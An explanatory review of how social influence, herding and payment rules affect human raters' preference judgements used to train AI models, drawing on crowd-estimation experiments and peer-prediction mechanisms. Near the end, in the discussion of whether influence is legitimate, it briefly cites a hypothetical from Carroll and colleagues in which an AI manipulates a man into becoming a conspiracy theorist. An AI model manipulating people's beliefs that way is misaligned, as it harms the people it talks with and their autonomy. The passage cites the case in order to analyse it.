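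A rater's first judgement of an item can still be influenced by suggestions shown with earlier items. Glickman and Sharot's participants carried the network's bias over from earlier trials into their first answers, so it is safer to collect a whole batch of first judgements before showing any suggestions.

### Whether revised judgements are better

If people improve their answers after seeing other people's, a developer might prefer the revised answers. Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether people's answers do improve.

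In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. Seeing other estimates made the group's answers much more alike without significantly reducing the group's collective error. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

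Individual students still became more accurate. Suppose two people estimate 80 and 120 when the truth is 110. After seeing each other's answers, they move to 95 and 105. Their average is still 100, so it is no more accurate, but their average squared error falls from 500 to 125. In training data, each revised label may likewise be better even though the whole collection contains no new information.

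In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the group could improve too. They recruited 1,360 people for tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone. Others were in networks of 40 and could revise their estimate twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who started closer to the truth revised their estimates less, so they pulled the others toward it. In centralised networks, one person had far more connections than the rest, and the group moved toward that person's estimate whether or not this brought it closer to the truth.

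Becker and colleagues argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement. But in a later experiment by Becker on financial forecasts, the group's average did not become more accurate, although individuals did.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) could help reconcile such findings. It reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the best network depends on the first estimates. Groups did better with equal influence when these estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but with unequal influence when a few people had guessed far too high, because a plain average gives those extreme guesses too much weight. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued, from a mathematical model, that the benefit of social influence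 depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd's first estimates are.

For ratings of AI answers, this evidence favours giving raters equal influence, because a choice between A and B cannot be extreme in the way a numerical guess can. Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, also concludes that decentralised networks improve crowds' judgements most reliably. When raters in a chat room defer to a researcher, the network is highly centralised, and their conclusions will be about as good as the researcher's.

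Centola notes that research on the wisdom of crowds assumes that a correct answer exists. Revised judgements may be worth having when raters are checking a date, but when they are choosing between two poems, the group has no correct answer to approach, and making their ratings more alike only hides how much they disagreed. Whether structured deliberation can improve such judgements is a separate question.

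Lorenz and colleagues also noticed that first estimates seemed more varied when students were not going to see each other's answers. They suggest that people may estimate more cautiously when they expect others to see their answers. If so, researchers should tell raters that their first judgement will stay private, or collect it before raters learn that a discussion will follow.

### Randomising order and hiding sources

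Raters may favour whichever answer appears first, or the one from a company they have heard others praise. Two measures address these biases at almost no cost. Randomising the order turns the preference for the first position into noise that averages out. Removing the models' names stops raters from using a brand's reputation as a clue to what most people like.

Evidence is mixed on whether labelling the source of an answer influences raters. Glickman and Sharot's participants deferred more to answers labelled as AI, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators found suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were labelled as AI-generated. If a label has to stay visible, a developer can vary it at random and measure its effect.

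Raters may still recognise a model by its style. Randomising the side of the screen each answer appears on also doesn't reduce the effect of a belief such as "people like long answers", because raters can see which answer is longer in either position.

### Repeating some items later

Asking a rater to judge the same pair again, in private and a week later, can reveal an influence that has since faded, though it does not block any influence. In the experiments with faces, the influence of a group's opinion faded.

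Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items in several forms. Repeating an item word for word tests whether a judgement lasts, rewording it tests whether the judgement depends on phrasing, and reversing a pair tests whether it depends on order. They looked at 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person had scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart. In 25 of them, the exchange gave the rater little basis for a preference, as with a greeting. In 14, the rater could reasonably have judged the exchange in more than one way. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

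Each repeat uses money that could have paid for a new comparison, so if 5% of a project's comparisons are repeats, it loses 5% of its new data. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a small repeated subset can be informative, though nobody knows how small it can be. Repeats help find unstable judgements, but a rater who always chooses what they think the majority likes will pass all of these tests.

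### Recording exposure and keeping a less exposed panel

Developers can't tell whether contact with a model has changed raters' taste unless they know how much contact each rater has had. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes identify raters, but usually omit what each rater had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. A useful record would also include which chatbots the rater uses at home and whether they used one for the task.

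Such records are easy to keep for paid work, but asking about private chatbot use is more intrusive, and people may not answer honestly. Records alone also can't show cause and effect. If heavy users prefer long answers, they may have learned to like them from chatbots, or they may use chatbots more because they already liked long answers.

Random starting dates would help separate these explanations. A developer could hire 400 raters and start a random half at once and the rest three months later. Both groups would then rate the same new pairs. The groups would have been alike at the start, so a difference in their ratings would probably come from the first group's three months of work. Some of the first group could spend those months rating text written by people, to separate the effect of exposure to the model's answers from the effect of practice at rating.

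The most demanding design is a permanent panel of people who have had little contact with AI answers. Only this design directly addresses the possibility that raters develop a lasting preference for the style of the answers they read, but that effect remains unproven.

A panel of people who avoid chatbots is also hard to maintain, because every comparison exposes them to more AI answers and the developer has to keep replacing them. They may also differ from chatbot users in age, work or attitude to technology, so the developer can't assume that their taste matches what users' taste was before they used chatbots. A small panel may work better as a check on the main group of raters than as a replacement for it. If the two groups increasingly disagree about the same kind of pair over several model releases, exposure to AI answers becomes a more likely explanation than a difference that was there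 from the start.

### Measuring the social weight

None of these designs measures J, the weight that raters give to what they think others prefer. Suppose a developer randomly divides raters into three groups, tells each something different about earlier choices, and gets these results for one pair:

| What raters are told | Share choosing A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% of earlier raters chose A | 69% | 0.80 |
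| 80% of earlier raters chose B | 40% | −0.41 |

The log-odds of choosing A are h + J(2p − 1), where h is the private gap, J(2p − 1) is the social term, and p is the share of raters they expect to choose A. If raters believe what they are told, p is 0.8 in the second group and 0.2 in the third, so 2p − 1 is 0.6 and −0.6, and the two groups' log-odds should differ by 1.2J. They differ by 1.21, so J is about 1. The private gap is the midpoint of the two groups' log-odds, 0.20.

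The estimate of J would have a margin of error of about 0.2 with 500 independent ratings in each of these two groups, and about 0.5 with 100 in each. A developer would also need to test many pairs of answers, since J may be larger when the two answers are hard to tell apart.

The group that was told nothing may still be guessing what others prefer. In this example, its log-odds match the private gap, as the formula predicts if raters expect an even split or if their guesses in each direction cancel out. If 65% of this group had instead chosen A, while the other two groups' results stayed the same, its log-odds would be 0.62, which is 0.42 above the private gap. With J at 1, these raters would be choosing as if they expected 71% of others to prefer A, even though they had seen no votes. Hiding votes would not have removed that part of the social term.

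Even h may not be purely personal taste, because it could include a rater's wish to teach an AI a norm, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention.

The calculation also depends on raters believing the figure. If they doubt it, their expectations change less than the formula assumes, and the estimate of J is too low. The developer can check by asking raters, after they choose, what share of others they expect to agree. J is then the difference in log-odds divided by twice the difference in expected shares.

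### Avoiding false statements

At least one of the two 80% figures must be false if both describe the same earlier raters. Lying to paid workers is an ethical problem in itself, and workers who find out may stop trusting the instructions for their real work. The lie could also affect later ratings, since students in the food experiment who saw false averages applied what they had learned to foods they had never seen rated.

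A developer can tell new raters different things about earlier votes without lying, by choosing which votes to report. Suppose 100 people have already rated the pair privately and 55 preferred A. If the developer divides them at random into 20 groups of five, on average about four groups will have four votes for A and one for B, and about two will have the reverse. The developer can then truthfully tell some new raters that four people in one group of five chose A, and tell others that four people in another group chose B.

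The wording has to make clear that the figure describes one small group, and the developer should explain afterwards how that group was chosen. Otherwise, a true statement could mislead raters about what most people prefer. A result from five people will also shift raters' expectations less than a claim about 80% of all raters, so the developer must ask what share of raters they now expect to prefer the answer. True statements can also teach raters a false rule, such as "people like long answers". The developer should therefore choose statements that favour long and short answers equally often, and keep the resulting ratings out of the training data.

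### Correcting ratings after collection

A developer who knows J and what raters expected can subtract the social term from the recorded log-odds. If 60% of raters chose A and expected 60% of others to choose A, a J of 1 gives a private share of 55%, while a J of 0.5 gives about 58%. The correction assumes that a J measured in one experiment also applies to other pairs and to expectations that raters formed on their own.

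Old datasets rarely include any such measurement. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) assumes that the public has a true but hidden opinion of a product, such as 50% who would give it five stars and 40% four, and models how herding makes the visible ratings differ from it. Recovering the true opinion requires a correct model of how people herd. Lederrey warns that the correlation between early and later ratings cannot provide that model, because a good product gets high ratings at both times even if nobody copies.

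Some earlier research suggested that no correction is necessary if enough people rate an item, because the average corrects itself. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show when this is true. In their model, each person sees the average so far and reports a mixture of that average and their own private rating:

reported rating = w × visible average + (1 − w) × private rating

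The weight w measures how easily a person is influenced. In the long run, each person's private rating counts in proportion to 1 − w, so people who resist influence count for more. The average eventually matches the one independent raters would have given if w is unrelated to people's private ratings, but stays permanently off if the two are related.

Suppose half of raters privately give an answer 90 out of 100 and the other half give it 50, for an average of 70. If the enthusiasts have a w of 0.2 and the critics a w of 0.6, the visible average settles at about 77. An answer that everyone privately rates 73 would then rank below the first answer, no matter how many people voted.

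The outcome can also depend on who rates first. Kontalexi and colleagues prove that the average rating can settle at only one value if people give it less weight the further it is from their own view. If people instead give more weight to a more distant average, and opinion is polarised, it can settle at either of two values, and a few early raters can determine which.

The same mechanism explains why social influence helped in Becker's decentralised networks. There too, people who resisted influence had more effect on the group's estimate, and they tended to be more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* uses how far each person resists other people's estimates to improve the group's answer.

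Giving more weight to raters who resist others' influence makes sense for questions of fact, where resistance can be a sign of knowledge. On questions of taste, resistance may only be a sign of stubbornness, and the extra weight would favour whatever stubborn raters happen to like. Measuring resistance directly also requires people's judgements from before and after they saw anyone else's. For questions of taste, a developer who has the earlier judgements can train on those instead.

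## Can payment rules draw out a rater's own judgement instead of a guess about others?

Paying raters to match each other rewards a good guess about what most people will choose. Economists and computer scientists have designed many rules meant to make honesty pay better, even when nobody knows the right answers. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and finds only sparse, weak evidence that they work.

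### Why paying for agreement rewards a guess

Suppose raters compare a longer and a shorter answer, and each earns $1 for matching another rater picked at random. Before reading the pair, they all expect 75% of raters to prefer the longer answer. A person's own reaction is some evidence of how others will react, so a rater who prefers the longer answer raises that estimate to 80%, and a rater who prefers the shorter one lowers it to 60%.

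| The rater privately prefers | $1 for any match: choosing longer | $1 for any match: choosing shorter | More for rare matches: choosing longer | More for rare matches: choosing shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1.07 | $0.80 |
| Shorter | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.60 |

If any match pays $1, a rater who prefers the shorter answer expects to earn 20 cents less by saying so. If all raters choose the answer with the higher expected pay, the developer records a unanimous preference for length. Lehmann calls such schemes disguised guessing games. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will label it "lynx", because few others will know the species.

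The last two columns divide the $1 by the share of raters expected to give that answer, so a match on the longer answer pays $1.33 and a match on the shorter one pays $4. Both kinds of rater now expect to earn more by answering honestly. A rater who prefers the shorter answer still expects it to lose, but thinks 40% of the others will choose it instead of the usual 25%. Choosing it therefore pays $1.60 on average, compared with $0.80 for the longer answer.

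### Peer prediction

This rule belongs to a family that began with *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005). The paper's peer prediction method turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will report. In the example, a report of "shorter" becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer, and a report of "longer" becomes a forecast of 80%. The rater's pay depends on the forecast's score, under a formula that gives the true probability the highest average score. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report, a rater who prefers the shorter answer expects −0.67 for reporting honestly and −0.78 for reporting "longer".

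The developer has to know the 75%, 80% and 60% figures in advance, which Lehmann considers unlikely in most real settings. Also, honesty is a rater's best choice only if the other raters are honest. With the multipliers in the table fixed in advance, honest raters would earn $1.20 on average, but raters who all agreed to always choose the shorter answer would earn $4 each.

### The Bayesian truth serum

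Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need to know these figures by collecting them from raters. Each rater chooses an answer and predicts what share of raters will choose each answer. The chosen answer earns the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and its average predicted share, and an accurate prediction earns a separate reward.

Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A and 40% choose B, but on average they predicted that 75% would choose A. Choosing B earns log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while choosing A earns log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. B earns more despite losing the vote, because more people chose it than the raters had predicted.

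Honest answers should earn more because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. In the earlier example, a rater who likes the shorter answer expects 40% of the others to choose it. That rater expects the average prediction to be only about 28%, because the 60% who like the longer answer will predict 20% and the rest will predict 40%. The rater therefore expects the shorter answer to be chosen more often than predicted. By the same reasoning, a rater who likes the longer answer can expect that one to be chosen more often than predicted.

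The original version needs many raters, because it compares predictions with the actual shares. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three.

In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the formula, so the experiments did not test the scoring itself. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When the donation was hypothetical, other participants said they would give 77%, but only 47% if the researchers used the method. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the method reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

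These experiments suggest that promising to reward honesty can reduce answers given to make a good impression, which is one form of compliance. But the promise is true only if other people are honest and the theory's other assumptions hold, so a developer who makes it may be misleading its workers. Weaver and Prelec also ran one experiment without the promise, in which they told participants only their scores. The participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which is some evidence that the scoring alone can encourage honesty.

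### What a surprisingly popular answer means for taste

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) used the same two questions to pick an answer rather than to set payments. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people chose than the group predicted. In the example where 60% vote for A, the rule picks B.

This makes sense when A is a common misconception. People who believe A expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the right answer is B also expect most people to choose A, because they know the mistake is common. Both groups overestimate the vote for A, so B gets more votes than predicted.

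*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that people could apply the rule to almost any topic, including moral questions, because it needs no answer key. MIT's project page *bayesian truth serum* lists artistic judgements among its applications. But if A and B are poems, there may be no hidden truth for a minority to know. Raters may just have misjudged how many people like A, and the rule would then choose B because of that error, even though 60% of them prefer A.

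The surprise may still be evidence about taste if raters leaned toward the majority they expected. In the formula with a social weight J, an expected share of 75% adds 0.5J to the log-odds of choosing A. The recorded 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If J is 1, the private gap is about −0.09, so only 48% privately prefer A, and B is the private favourite. If J is zero, 60% privately prefer A. Private preferences are evenly split when J is about 0.8. A developer who wants to use the rule to measure taste therefore still needs an experiment to measure J, though the raters' predictions supply the expected share needed for the correction.

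In theory, payment rules can draw out honest reports of taste even when there is no correct answer. *Collective Revelation* uses the example of asking people whether they prefer red or white wine. The proof that honest answers earn more assumes that each person's preference is an independent random draw from a distribution everyone knows. If people formed their taste for wine by copying each other, the draws are not independent.

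### A rule designed for comparisons

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a payment rule for the comparisons that RLHF collects. Each rater needs to judge only one pair and makes no predictions.

Suppose the first rater compares answers X and Y. A second rater compares a third answer, Z, with Y, and a third rater compares Z with X. When the first rater chooses X, the rule pays them a bonus if Z beats Y and charges them a penalty if Z beats X. The reasoning is that someone who prefers X to Y has evidence that X is strong and Y is weak, so Z should be more likely to beat Y than to beat X.

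Coding each choice as 1 or −1, the payment is:

pay = s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

Here s₁ is 1 if the first rater chooses X over Y, s₂ is 1 if the second chooses Z over Y, and s₃ is 1 if the third chooses Z over X.

| Z against Y | Z against X | Pay for choosing X | Pay for choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z wins | X wins | 2 | −2 |
| Z wins | Z wins | 0 | 0 |
| Y wins | X wins | 0 | 0 |
| Y wins | Z wins | −2 | 2 |

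In the first row, the other two raters' choices put X above Z and Z above Y, so the rule rewards choosing X over Y. If raters choose at random, the bonuses and penalties cancel on average. A flat fee of 2 would keep the total from falling below zero.

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters choose X over Y more than half the time, and Y over Z more than half the time, they must choose X over Z more often than they choose X over Y or Y over Z. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. If 60% of raters choose X over Y and 70% choose Y over Z, the model predicts that 78% will choose X over Z. The proof also assumes that raters have no reason to favour either answer before judging them, and that all raters draw their judgements from the same population.

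Under these assumptions, a rater earns the most by being honest when the others are honest. No other outcome in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, although raters would earn the same if everyone reported the opposite of what they think. The rule may require extra comparisons so that every pair has suitable partners, but never more than six times the original number.

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on existing data by calculating what people would have earned. In one dataset, 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The team chose these people partly for their similar tastes, to fit the assumptions.

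The other dataset covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and was used to test a version of the payment rule that rewards agreement with a friend and penalises agreement with a stranger. When the question was whether a user listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers would have earned 0.37 on average and random ones almost nothing. Nobody in either dataset answered with these payments in mind. The comparison with random answers also doesn't show that honest answers earn more than good guesses about the majority's answer, which would tempt a rater more than answering at random.

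The rule can fail when tastes are polarised. Chen, Feng and Yu give the example of people ranking phone features, where early adopters want new technology and late adopters want low prices and ease of use. If an early adopter's pay depends on the answers of two late adopters, they may earn more by lying. The team considers its assumption of similar raters reasonable for judging the quality of language models' answers, but not for political opinions.

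### Bonuses above a cutoff, and whole rankings

Under the rules so far, honesty earns raters the highest average pay, but raters may care more about reaching a cutoff. A vendor might pay a bonus only to the top quarter of raters, or stop hiring those below a certain score. A rater might then prefer a strategy with a lower average but a better chance of reaching the cutoff.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard. If the other raters are honest, an honest rater must be at least as likely to score at or above any given level as a rater using any other strategy. Their "enforced agreement" rule meets this standard for questions with two possible answers. It fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. If the target is 50 of each and a rater says "longer" 70 times, the rule switches 20 of those reports at random,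 then pays for agreement with other raters. A rater therefore gains nothing by saying "longer" more often to match the majority. In simulations based on real labelling data, combining this rule with a bonus for scores above a cutoff was the cheapest way to get a given amount of effort from raters.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) met the same standard for rankings. A rater earns a point for each pair of answers that another rater put in the same order and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. Two rankings of four answers contain six pairs, so agreeing on five and disagreeing on one earns four points. The proof holds even when some raters are more accurate than others.

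This rule pays raters for plain agreement, which seemed to reward guessing the majority. It works in the proof because nothing distinguishes the answers before anyone reads them, so a rater's own reading is the best available clue to how others will rank them. But a rater who already believes that most people like long answers can also use that belief to predict the rankings. The rule then has the fault shown in the first table and doesn't protect against that part of the social term.

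Raters could also get the top score by all copying the order on the screen. Shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater prevents this by leaving no common order to copy. On the sushi data, people's real rankings generally earned more than random ones, but there were some scores they were no more likely to reach. The more the researchers scrambled a person's ranking, the less it earned on average.

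### Players who learned to lie together

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested how people respond to a peer prediction rule when they can see what it pays. Players in an online game each received a candy in secret and then reported which kind it was. In the first version, three players repeated this for 20 rounds, and these payments applied:

| | You report M&M's | You report gummy bears |
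|---|---|---|
| Another player reports M&M's | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| Another player reports gummy bears | $0.10 | $1.20 |

Each player would earn an average of 91 cents a round if everyone was honest, and $1.50 if everyone always reported M&M's. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier reports. The share of games in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

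Changing the payments stopped most of this coordination but did not make players honest. In one four-player version, identical reports paid 15 cents each, while honest reports paid an average of 50 cents. Fewer than 2% of games settled on identical reports, and none settled on honest ones. When players instead received a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

This is strong evidence that people can fail to choose an honest outcome even when one exists in theory. But as Lehmann points out, the game favoured flat pay because reporting the candy took no effort. Comparing two long answers takes effort, and flat pay gives a rater no financial reason to read them. The players also met the same partners for many rounds and knew that a false report was acceptable. A developer could give raters a new partner for each pair of answers, which would make it harder for them to learn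 a common strategy from experience.

### A shared cue, and the case for checking

Raters can coordinate their reports without experience of each other if they can all see the same cue. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, 2016) give the example of students who grade essays by length or formatting instead of reading them. They prove that a payment rule based only on raters' reports cannot guarantee that honest judgement pays best if its designer doesn't know how those reports are related. If careful reading takes effort, then under any such rule there are situations in which every rater would do better by following the cue.

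Under the bonus-penalty rule, raters can earn more by always choosing the longer answer than by reading carefully. If they all choose by length, the first rater earns 2 when the third answer's length falls between the other two, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise earns nothing, for an average of 0.67. If they read carefully instead, and each choice matches a shared ranking by quality 75% of the time, the average is 0.67 × (2 × 0.75 − 1)², or 0.17. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that raters know nothing about the answers except their own judgement. Shuffling the answers would not help, because raters could still see which one is longer.

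Peer prediction can also score language models' answers without human raters, as in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026). But models trained on similar data may share cues too.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a simpler scheme. The developer compares a random sample of each rater's work with a trusted evaluator's ratings of the same items, pays for agreement on that sample, and pays a flat rate for the rest. A rater's pay no longer depends on what other raters do.

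Suppose careful reading costs a rater the equivalent of 10 cents, and agreeing with the trusted evaluator pays $2. If careful reading raises the chance of agreement from 50% to 55%, it adds 10 cents to the rater's expected pay on a checked item, so the developer would have to check every item. If it raises the chance to 75%, it adds 50 cents, and checking 20% of items is enough.

Adding peer payments to the unchecked items can increase the share of items the developer must check. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents for matching another rater, and all the others choose by length. A careful rater matches them only half the time, and so earns an average of 25 cents less per unchecked item than one who also chooses by length. The developer would have to check about 47% of items to make careful reading worthwhile. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under natural conditions, no peer prediction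 rule they examined needs fewer checks than flat pay. They also report that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large university class over three years.

Such checks suit questions like whether code runs or a date is correct. For a choice between two poems, the trusted evaluator's judgement is also a matter of personal taste, and the scheme pays raters to guess that taste. Screening raters by their agreement with the developer's researchers has the same fault.

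### Honest reports of a view formed by the herd

All these rules are meant to stop raters from misreporting what they think. A rater who has internalised the majority's view reports it honestly, and the rules pay for that report as they would for any other. The same is true of a rater who has come to like long answers after months of reading them.

Payments can even rise as raters influence each other. In the bonus-penalty example, careful raters earn 0.17 on average when their choices match a shared ranking 75% of the time. If exposure to the same model makes their tastes more alike and 85% of choices match, the average nearly doubles to 0.33. A developer who took higher payments as a sign of better work would conclude that the ratings had improved.

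Developers who use these rules still have to hide earlier votes, because a rater who sees those votes may sincerely come to agree with the majority.

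## Are preferences formed alone a better guide than preferences formed with others?

Hiding votes and paying for honesty both protect the judgement a rater would reach alone. They improve the training data only if that judgement is a better guide than one formed with others. It often is, but a rater working alone can miss an error that a colleague would have pointed out, or misjudge what other people find rude.

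### The case for judging alone

Copying loses information, as in a cascade, even when only some raters do it. Suppose 101 raters judge which of two answers is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge separately, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 20 of them copy one colleague, the figure falls to about 71%, because those 21 votes are either all correct or all wrong.

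Forming preferences alone also keeps minority views visible. If 30% of raters privately prefer an answer, but everyone leans toward the expected majority with a social weight J of 1, only about 19% choose it. This loss matters most when the minority knows something others do not. Coyne points out that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. For example, a wheelchair user may be the only rater to notice that a travel answer assumes the reader can climb stairs.

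Hiding raters' choices from each other stops the first few raters, or a developer who picks which opinions to display, from steering the result. Fair rules for counting votes do not offer the same protection. Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision, and it commonly treats voters and their preferences as fixed, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. One standard requirement is that if every voter prefers A to B, the result must rank A above B. A rule that meets this requirement ranks A above B even if the other voters came to prefer A because the first two did.

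### The case for judging with others

In the experiments on group estimates, individuals became more accurate after seeing other people's answers, so a developer who keeps only raters' first judgements of fact may be keeping mistakes the raters would have corrected.

Some standards, such as politeness, also depend on how a community would react to a reply, so a rater with no idea of other people's reactions could not apply them. For such standards, removing the whole social term would remove part of what the developer asked for.

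Preferences formed alone also depend on how people are asked about them. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Asking a rater who works alone to choose between two answers can therefore help create the preference it is meant to measure.

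Preferences formed alone can also reflect a lack of good options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people unintentionally adjust to fit what they can get. If chatbots handle someone's first language badly, for example, that person might come to prefer short answers in English. Nobody pressured them into this preference, and a private rating would record it accurately, but talking to people who have had better answers could show them what they were missing.

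### What makes an influence legitimate

If other people and circumstances shape every preference, a developer needs a way to decide which influences to accept. Four possible tests are whether the person knows about the influence, whether it works through reasons, whether its effect can be reversed, and whether the person endorses the change on reflection.

Suppose two raters compare two answers about Paris and prefer the longer one, which says the city has been the capital since 987. A colleague tells one rater that this claim is misleading because French kings governed from Versailles for about a century. The other rater sees that 80 of 100 earlier raters chose the shorter answer. Both switch to the shorter answer, and their labels in the training data are the same.

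| Test | Persuaded by a colleague's argument | Copied a vote count |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Usually passes, since the rater can name the argument | May fail, since the rater may not notice the effect of the count |
| Reasons | Passes if the argument is sound | Passes weakly for facts, fails for personal taste |
| Reversibility | Passes if the rater switches back on learning that the argument is false | Passes if the rater switches back on learning that the count is false |
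| Endorsement | Likely to pass | Depends on whether the rater thinks the earlier voters judged for themselves |

A colleague's argument and a vote count can both change a rater's preference, but they differ most clearly in the reasons they give. The argument is about the answer itself, so the rater can check it and apply it to other answers. The vote count suggests that something may be wrong with the longer answer, but the rater can't tell from it what the problem is. If the raters were choosing between two poems, the count would give them no reason to enjoy one more than the other. Whether raters are aware of the influence does not reliably separate the two cases, because a rater may knowingly copy the votes to save time.

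However, being able to give a reason is not enough. One-sided arguments raised people's ratings of wrong answers in the experiment by Palta and colleagues, and some of Wu's participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. A developer who lets raters discuss an answer could store the argument with any revised label so that someone else can check it.

Checking whether a preference can be reversed can reveal an influence that continues after the reason for it is gone. Suppose a rater comes to prefer the shorter of two answers after seeing how many others voted for it. If the rater still prefers that answer after learning that someone invented the vote count, the count cannot justify the preference. But a legitimate change may also be hard to reverse. For example, someone who has learned to enjoy difficult poetry cannot easily go back to finding it dull.

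Endorsement on reflection fails as a test if the influence has also changed the standards the person reflects with. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he is glad of the change afterwards.

The tests require information about how each rater reached a judgement. The study of mosquito nets in Kenya showed that choices alone do not reveal why people follow each other.

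### How much independence each role needs

How independent raters should be depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, and exercising authority. Evidence can concern facts or a community's standards. The tasks below are Coyne's examples, and the last column shows what each role implies for independence.

| Role | Example | Independence needed |
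|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Choosing between an excited and a neutral tone | Little, since raters need to know what the designers want |
| Giving evidence about facts | Checking advice on a medicine dose | Separate first judgements, followed by an exchange of evidence |
| Giving evidence about community standards | Judging whether repeating a song's lyrics is offensive | Independence from designers and from other raters |
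| Exercising authority | Deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy | Independence from designers, but not necessarily from other raters |

A rater who extends the designers' judgement stands in for them, and the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. Coyne thinks this role often suits questions of style, because a company has a reputational interest in how its chatbot talks. A rater who gives evidence provides a reason to believe something, so designers who ignore that evidence may be acting irrationally.

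When raters have authority, their judgments give designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree. They have this authority because they are a representative group of the population, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Legislators debate before they vote, so discussion among these raters can be legitimate. But a company that coaches or screens them for agreement, while describing its model as publicly controlled, may appear to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

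Results can be distorted when instructions don't make clear whether raters should report their own reaction or what they think most people would say. Suppose 60% of a community finds a phrase offensive. Half the raters report their own reaction, and 60% of them call the phrase offensive. The other half report what they think most people would say, and all of them correctly answer "offensive". The developer then records that 80% of raters called the phrase offensive, although every rater reasonably answered the question as they understood it.

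Agreement between raters may be a sign of accuracy when they are checking a fact. But when raters represent a community, the developer also needs to record their disagreement, so the percentage of raters who chose each answer is more informative than the majority's verdict.

Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for different qualities, each with its own role for raters. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the results when, for example, the most accurate answer is also the most offensive. Coyne replies that the same three roles apply to that decision, but this doesn't settle who should make it.

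### Rules chosen by public vote

Many people affected by AI are not experts in it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that giving the public broad control over AI typically requires some deliberation. Researchers have tried several ways of exposing people to other views before they decide.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could add their own statements after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

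The researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller support a statement. Its overall support is 77%, but its score is only 0.38, below the cutoff of about 0.72, so it would not become a rule.

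*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring weakens this objection, but mainly for minorities large and distinct enough to form their own group. If 5% of one group strongly opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores about 0.95.

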